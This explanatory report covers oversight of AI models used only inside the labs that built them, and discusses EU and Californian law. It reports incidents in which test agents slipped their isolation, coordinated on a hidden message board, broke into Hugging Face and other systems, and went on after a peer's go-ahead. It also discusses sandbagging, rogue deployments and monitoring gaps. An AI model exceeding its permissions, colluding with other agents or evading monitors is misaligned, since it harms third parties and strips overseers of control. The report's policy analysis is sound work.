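# Supervising AI Models That Are Used Only Inside the Lab That Built Them

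## What is an internally deployed model, and why compare it with a bank's risk model?

An internally deployed model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer uses for real work inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. The developers discussed here are mostly frontier developers ("labs"), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staff at these labs use new models to write software, run experiments, produce training data and check other models. Labs now give much of that work to agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code execution.

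Most oversight of AI starts when a product reaches customers, so it can miss a model that the lab has not released and may never release. Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Large banks build statistical models for their own use, to estimate how much they could lose. A flawed model can still cost depositors and taxpayers a great deal, so officials approve these models and inspect how banks use them.

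### Between testing and release

A lab trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and may eventually release it to a few customers or to everyone. Testing means measuring the model on tasks whose results nobody depends on, such as a fixed set of programming problems. Internal deployment begins when someone depends on the results, for example when the model fixes code that the lab will use to train its successor. The model may be identical in both cases. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) draw the boundary where a system is operating and generating value for the organisation that built it, and count earlier work as development.

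*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier companies first deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing, evaluation and iteration. On that description, testing and use overlap in practice, because a lab learns some things about a new model by letting staff work with it.

Labs nonetheless treat the start of internal use as a separate decision. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to wide use by staff. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. OpenAI has paused the internal deployment of a new model after incidents, which suggests that it treats internal use as more than a late phase of testing.

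### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about whether a model still counts as internally deployed once customers can use it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording.

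*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for privileged tasks, even if outsiders can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the lab's own research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

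The choice of definition matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic deployed first inside the company and then, in April 2026, offered to a small set of outside customers. Read strictly, the exclusive-use definition stopped covering the model then, even though Anthropic kept using it internally as before. The privileged-task definition still covered it. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside access is irrelevant to most concerns, because how much autonomy the lab gives the model, what controls surround it and how far it automates AI research matter as much after a release as before.

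The exclusive-use definition has some merit, because if no outsider has used a model, people outside the lab will struggle to judge how capable it is or how much harm a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues accept this and propose calling such systems "unreleased models". They also expect their own definition to cover nearly all of them, since a lab that keeps a model to itself will very likely give it privileged tasks. Their definition may still miss a few cases. For example, Kwon and Casper worry about a company that runs a powerful system on its users' private data to keep them engaged, which is not on the list of privileged tasks.

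Definitions of this kind determine which models a lab has to account for. In its safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks, Anthropic promises regular risk reports on all its public models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covers internally deployed models only when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Anthropic can therefore leave out an unreleased model that it judges no riskier than its public models. If a regulator adopted the exclusive-use definition, a lab could take its most heavily used internal agent out of scope by giving one customer access to it. The broader definition is more useful for supervision because it includes any model that its developer relies on for real work, whether or not it has been released.

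### Models at work inside labs

According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model's internal use in unusual detail. Staff used it for research and development, model training, security and building safeguards, with frequent human involvement in some settings but not in others. Long internal use before release is not new. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public could use it.

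Other models may never be released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it calls "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the best model it had released by then. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates as a normal part of research. It also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

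Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that labs would hold back more of their best models for commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its owner than the fees customers would pay for it, and keeping it in-house prevents competitors from examining it. By late 2026, safety was also a reason. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) described a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, based on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

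### How internal use differs from a product

The evaluation group METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that powerful AI mainly endangers outsiders who never bought or used the model. Cars and drugs mainly endanger their buyers, so crash tests and clinical trials before sale make sense. But thieves might steal an AI model, employees might misuse it, or an agent might pursue goals that nobody intended while it works on the lab's own systems. A test just before release comes too late to guard against these dangers if the lab has already been using the model for months.

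Internal models also tend to run with fewer safeguards. Before a release, developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful output. They often keep a "helpful-only" version for internal use, which has not been trained to refuse and complies with any request. This version is useful to researchers because it lets them find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but anyone who gets hold of it gets those abilities too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) surveyed labs on their safeguards, and one of the options was to limit staff to temporary access to helpful-only models for legitimate research needs.

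Stix and colleagues conjecture that companies face pressure to use weaker safeguards on internal models, since safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable and a company has less reputation at stake with its own staff than with customers. Safeguards can also be missing by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case involving outside contractors.

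Internal models also differ in what they can access. A customer's chatbot cannot change the code on the developer's servers, but an internal agent may be able to read and edit the lab's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees can often rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. When Stix and colleagues wrote, they found no public evidence of what labs allowed their internal models to do, so they reasoned from what would be useful.

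Anthropic used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, including for work that drew on the company's computing resources, but did not let it manage access controls. Anthropic considered several routes by which the model could cause serious harm, including planting hidden flaws in code and corrupting training data for future models. It concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, and that limits on its permissions therefore could not rule out any of these routes.

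An internal model is also hard to assess because it can change at any time. Paying customers want a model that behaves consistently, which pushes developers towards numbered releases with pauses between them. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems don't face this pressure. Engineers can retrain them on company data, attach them to other systems or split them into variants whenever they like, so an assessment from last month may describe a configuration that no longer exists. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report on internal models, but find no natural moment in a model's life to ask for a report. They therefore propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the lab's use changes significantly.

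Perhaps the largest difference is who can notice a fault. Millions of people use a released model, researchers and rivals examine it, and journalists write about it. This produces what Kwon and Casper call observable signals, which reach a regulator whatever the company chooses to disclose. Only employees see an internal model at work. They may well spot a problem, but the company largely controls what anyone else hears about it.

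### Why a bank gains when its model reports low risk

A bank risk model is a bank's own statistical model of its possible losses. Regulators call it an "internal model", a term unrelated to AI labs. The bank does not sell it, competitors do not see it, and the supervisor is the only outsider with a full view of how it works. The comparison with AI rests on this privacy and on the harm that some of the model's errors do to outsiders.

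A bank that owns $100 million of loans and securities might have paid for them with $92 million from depositors and other lenders and $8 million from its owners. The owners' $8 million is the bank's capital. Capital is the part of the funding that the bank does not have to pay back, not cash in a vault. If the loans and securities lose $5 million in value, the bank still has $95 million to cover its $92 million of debt, and the owners bear the whole loss. If the loans and securities lose $10 million, the bank has only $90 million to cover that debt. The owners lose their entire $8 million, and the missing $2 million has to come from depositors and other lenders, a deposit insurance fund or taxpayers.

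Governments impose a capital requirement, the minimum share of its funding that a bank must raise from its owners. A riskier bank needs more capital, so someone has to measure the risk. For some purposes, supervisors let large banks do this with their own models.

Suppose, as a great simplification, that the owners must put up enough money to cover the loss the bank's model predicts for a bad year. The owners have $8 million, and the bank earns 5% a year on its assets and pays 4% on its borrowing. In one case the model predicts a loss of 8% of assets, and in the other 5%. In both cases the bank grows as far as the rule permits.

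| | Model predicts an 8% loss | Model predicts a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' money | $8m | $8m |
| Deposits and other borrowing | $92m | $152m |
| Total assets | $100m | $160m |
| Profit in a normal year | $1.32m | $1.92m |
| Owners' loss if assets fall 8% | $8m | $8m |
| Loss to everyone else if assets fall 8% | none | $4.8m |

The lower estimate raises the owners' yearly profit by almost half. Their worst case stays the same, because they cannot lose more than the $8 million they put in. Other people bear the extra risk. Lenders to an ordinary company would notice that it had less capital and charge more, but depositors with government insurance have little reason to check. A bank can arrive at a lower estimate without fraud. Anyone who builds a risk model has to choose which years of data to use and how to treat rare events, and a bank can prefer the choices that reduce the capital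 it needs while defending each of them on technical grounds.

AI labs face no capital requirement, but a lab that judges a model to be low-risk can put it to work sooner, with wider permissions and less human review. The lab gets the benefit, while part of any harm would fall on others. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because published claims leave a written record that regulators can later hold against them. This deters developers only if someone eventually discovers the deception, and the researchers concede that outsiders cannot easily confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them. The comparison with banks is limited, most obviously because a bank's model measures a danger that lies in its loans and trades, whereas an AI agent can do the damage itself.

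### Rules, audit, evaluation and supervision

People discussing AI often conflate several ways that outsiders can check a private model. In regulation by rule, a legislature or agency states in advance what a company must do and penalises it for failing to. In an audit, an independent party compares a company's records or conduct with a stated standard and gives an opinion. Evaluation is testing the model itself to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and act on it with discretion, even if the company has broken no specific rule.

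Government inspectors supervise nuclear power plants in the United States this way. They work on site and, as Kwon and Casper note, can see monitoring data in real time. A bank's risk model is subject to all four kinds of check. The capital formula is a rule, auditors review the accounts, and specialists test the model's predictions against what happened. The supervisor can review all of this and decide whether the bank may keep using the model, and on what terms.

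## What evidence is there that models used only inside a lab can harm outsiders?

Such supervision costs money and can slow a company down, so the case for it depends on whether a model can harm people who never use it. Until 2026, that case rested mainly on argument. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed other incidents.

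### Routes to harm

The route to harm that safety researchers discuss most begins with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues focus on "scheming" models, which do this covertly and strategically. Suppose a lab uses such a model for AI research without noticing the problem. The model writes training code, generates data and grades other models, so it helps build its successor, which may end up with the same unintended goals. If the model also does some of the lab's safety research, it helps produce the checks that should detect the problem. Meanwhile, it gains access to more and more of the lab's resources.

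These harms don't require a dramatic act. In its August risk report, Anthropic deals separately with "diffuse sandbagging", where a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. If those tasks were safety research, the lab could fall behind on safety without any single result looking suspicious.

Harm can also come from people who exploit a model's privileged access. A spy or a resentful employee who took control of an internal agent would gain its access to the lab's systems. A thief could use the agent to copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model elsewhere. With the weights of a helpful-only version, the thief could use the model to attack hospitals or banks, and the lab could not switch it off. A saboteur might instead plant a flaw in a model that the lab later sells to millions of customers.

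Stix and colleagues also worry about models that do exactly what their owners want, though this part of the case is still conjecture. If a model can do AI research, the company that is furthest ahead can use it to get further ahead. The researchers suggest this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. A few people might then gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before any government noticed.

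Some test evidence on misalignment existed before the July incident. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. It expected this limit to change substantially within months.

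### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in there mainly to "Internal Model 1", one of several research models that the company began training in May and June and did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, also took part. When the story broke, OpenAI called the main model involved "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). "Pre-release" suggests that a model will face a safety review before customers get it, but a model that the company never plans to release may never reach such a review.

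The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions, set up an improvised message board and began looking for answers elsewhere. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board.

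On July 9 an agent broke into an application that belonged to a customer of another cloud company, Modal. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials. They then went back into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Most of them already had the answer they needed. They had read a public description of the test and concluded that the answer alone would not earn the points. In OpenAI's version it was enough, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

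The damage was modest compared with large data breaches. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models that other developers download. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Still, the victims had no part in the test and had not agreed to its risks.

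OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An internal team saw them using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the later security response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team's repair happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board.

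Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alert about its own systems. In this case, outsiders saw signs of a fault in an internal model only because the model had broken into their servers.

OpenAI also found that the test lacked the standing instructions, filters and second system for reviewing risky actions that come with its products. It later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is some of the best evidence that conditions inside a lab can make a model more dangerous than it would be as a product.

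Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

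The case is imperfect evidence about internal deployment for two reasons. First, the agents were being tested and nobody was relying on their work, so a supervisor whose authority began with internal deployment would have stepped in too late. Second, Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the attacks themselves, so the missing safeguards and the slow response seem to explain more of what happened than any great lead in capability.

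### Other incidents and the pause in training

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four took place in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Neither customers nor staff were using the models for ordinary work.

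Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what the models had done, and disclosed three cases in July. In August, staff found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. The batch included a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and staff found it because they were preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, to review.

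In a fifth Claude incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5, and the test took place outside the lab, so the incident is evidence of what such models may do without safeguards but provides little evidence about internal use.

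OpenAI now publishes reports on individual cases of misalignment. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites one in which an agent contacted an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

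The incidents also interrupted training. OpenAI isolated the weights of Internal Model 1 and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning. Such a pause is costly, which suggests the companies took the danger seriously. OpenAI's pause was also voluntary, and the company set its own conditions for restarting.

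### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argues in its August report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of mid-July. It considers the models unlikely to be very good at doing harm undetected, expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It also thinks its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic attributes most of this risk to internal use of its models and considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely by comparison.

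Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's first review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

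This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears, because limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, whereas good safeguards may still work on next year's model. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models are better at covert action than it believes, and that abilities change suddenly as models grow. Anyone who read only the public version would also have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

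METR took a second look at the report's section on automated research in November, with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger.

### How far ahead are internal models?

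If a lab's internal models are barely better than its public ones, outsiders can learn most of what they need by studying the public ones. By its own account, Anthropic was roughly in this position in July 2026. It judged its unreleased Model 2 to be slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though worse in some areas.

The gap depends on how long a lab keeps a model to itself and how fast its models improve in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on speed. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, computing use and test results for released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the main calculation. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines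 results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview in-house for at least six weeks. At twice the old pace of progress, a model held back for six weeks gets as far ahead as one held back for twelve weeks used to. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the data, so six weeks now could be equivalent to between about seven and seventeen weeks at the old pace.

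METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. If the guess is right, internal models are already helping to widen the gap between themselves and public models, which is the first step in the argument about concentrated power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

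Readers cannot check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable commercial concern.

### Reasons for doubt

The speed-up may be much smaller, since METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. A model could improve quickly at those without improving much at choosing what to work on or interpreting ambiguous results, which make up much of research. OpenAI expects other companies'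 models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking abilities soon, in which case no lab would keep such a lead for long.

The incidents can also be read as fairly benign. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on an exam, and nothing in the company's account suggests they wanted to harm Hugging Face. Anthropic blames its own incidents on a failure of operational security and on two faults it had described before, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in. On this view, it is too early to talk of scheming, and labs need better-sealed test environments and ways for an agent to give up on an impossible task.

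That seems right as a description of motive, but it is less reassuring about harm, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers harms the company even if it was only trying to get a better score. The agents' reasoning also shows that some recognised the problem. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. Another stopped over a similar doubt, then carried on when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The incident therefore gives a good deal of support to the idea that ordinary training can produce agents that knowingly exceed their permissions, but little to the idea of a model with a secret plan.

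Another argument is that internal use is safer than public use because trained staff work with the model in a controlled setting. This is persuasive for deliberate misuse, because a lab can vet and monitor its few thousand employees, whereas a public model may have hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will want help with a crime. Staff can also stop a run, and Rein observes that current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and the models' written reasoning.

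The record is worse for harm that starts with the agent itself. OpenAI's staff had the evidence in late May and again in June, but the tests continued until July 19. Anthropic had the January transcripts on file for months. Trained people lowered the risk only when someone read the right record, understood it and had the authority to stop the work. Rein also warns that a capable agent might learn to tamper with the software that records its behaviour.

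The remaining risk is hard to determine, partly because the companies' statements are so general. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

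## What does the law require for a model that is never released?

What a lab must tell officials about an internal model depends on where the lab operates and how courts will interpret a few phrases in the law. Suppose that a company in California finishes training a model in January. From February to October, its staff use the model as an AI research agent that writes training code, generates data and runs experiments. In November the company switches to a successor. It never sells the first model or gives any outsider access to it. Both the company and the model meet every size threshold in the laws discussed below.

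California requires this company to assess the risks of those nine months of use and to send officials a confidential summary every quarter. In the European Union (EU), lawyers disagree about whether the main AI law applies. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI.

### Does internal use count in Europe?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, grew out of European rules on product safety, and most of its duties begin when a product reaches the market. The Act treats an AI model, which is the trained network, differently from an AI system, which combines a model with other parts such as an interface and tools. The heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect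 it against theft and report serious incidents.

"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time. This includes supplying it for use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for its first use, either to somebody else or "for own use in the Union". This definition covers only systems, although "own use" sounds like internal deployment. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, and does not mention putting them into service.

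Pistillo (2025) argues in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act can apply even to a model that is never released. The argument depends on Recital 97. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts can use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A lab that wants a model to work as a researcher has to give it tools to edit code and start experiments, and the model and tools together form a system. If staff use of that system is "own use", the model inside it counts as placed on the market and the Act's duties for models apply. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but not those built on its most capable models.

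The argument applies only if there is some connection with Europe. An engineer using the agent in the company's Paris office might be enough, although Pistillo thinks it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". It might also be enough if the agent ran in California and sent its research results to staff in Paris, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. A company that kept both the agent and its results out of Europe would face much less risk under EU law.

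The best argument against coverage also comes from Recital 97, which exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption in a footnote but does not discuss it. The law firm Weil relies on it in *Are you a GPAI model provider* to conclude that the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

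Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as placed on the market, and so falls outside the exemption, if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

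The dispute over the Californian model may therefore depend on what "essential" means. If the agent wrote much of the training code for a chatbot that the company later sold in Europe, officials could argue that the company would not have had the chatbot without the agent. The company could answer that it sold chatbots before it had the agent, and that its engineers could have written the code themselves, though more slowly. The officials' argument gets stronger as a lab uses AI for more of its development work.

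### The research exemptions

The company could also point to the Act's exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion in its definition of a general-purpose model. A company that never sells its model might argue that all nine months came before either event. Pistillo replies that a system enters service when staff start to use it, so Article 2(8) stops applying then. Kwon and Casper read the article in much the same way.

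Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This could cover AI research, but a lab rarely builds a general-purpose model for a single purpose. Under Recital 25, other AI systems that people use for research remain subject to the Act.

Pistillo also argues that "scientific" research does not include work on products. As a guide, he uses the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats experiments more lightly if they are done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. An AI equivalent might be a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault. An agent that improves the training of commercial models would not qualify.

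He concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as it is at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded work as scientific research. A new learning method could be both a scientific result and the basis of next year's product. Even so, the words "sole purpose" make it hard for the Californian company to use Article 2(6). The exemption for internal processes is probably the bigger obstacle to EU coverage.

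Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, but that its guidelines contain no significant explanation. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house falls outside the Act. That is sound advice for a company's lawyers, but it does not show that the duties apply to such a model.

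### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

Providers can show that they meet the Act's model duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code spells out what a covered company should do, but it does not bring more models within the Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents. Kwon and Casper think the incident rules apply even if the company never releases the model.

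Officials get most of the detail only when a company places a model on the market. At that point, a signatory has to produce a Model Report with its test results. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper expect officials to see mainly the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Officials might still learn something about an internal model from the report on a released one, because that report must outline how the company plans to develop the released model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If the Californian company already sold a chatbot in Europe, it might have to mention that an unreleased agent was working on the next version.

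Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, has had the power to evaluate models and restrict access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) says the requests went to more than 30 recipients. They cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one of the security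 questions is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Hugging Face break-in raised the question of unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

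Some lawyers reject this reading. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. OpenAI did inform the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report it, but may not require reports of future incidents.

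The Commission official's position would give the Commission little power over the Californian agent. It concerns tests, whereas the agent spent nine months doing the company's real work. It would also let officials act only after an escape had affected Europe.

### What California requires

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, explicitly covers internal use. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model, which means making the model available to a third party. The Californian company would therefore not have to publish one for its agent. But SB 53 gives large developers separate duties for models that they use themselves.

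The company must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must review these assessments as part of any decision to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send a summary of the assessments every quarter to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's emergency-management agency. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use.

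SB 53 does not define "extensively". In February, perhaps ten researchers try the agent on side projects. By April it writes most of the team's experimental code, and by June it works through the night without supervision. The company could argue that its use became extensive in any of those months. Kwon and Casper note that the statute gives no guidance on whether to consider the duration of use, its volume or how far the company relies on the results.

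The quarterly summaries do not depend on that word, because the California Legislature required a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company that has not yet made an assessment may have nothing to summarise.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The amended bill requires confidential summaries instead. Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. They limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause harm, so the state may not learn of a serious failure that staff contained in time.

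If the company left something important out of its summaries, the state would most likely learn of it from an employee. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must let them report concerns anonymously through an internal channel and update them monthly on its investigation. An engineer who uses the agent every day but has no responsibility for safety may not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection.

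### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looks at SB 53 a year after it passed and explains it as a way to collect evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies should then verify what the companies tell them.

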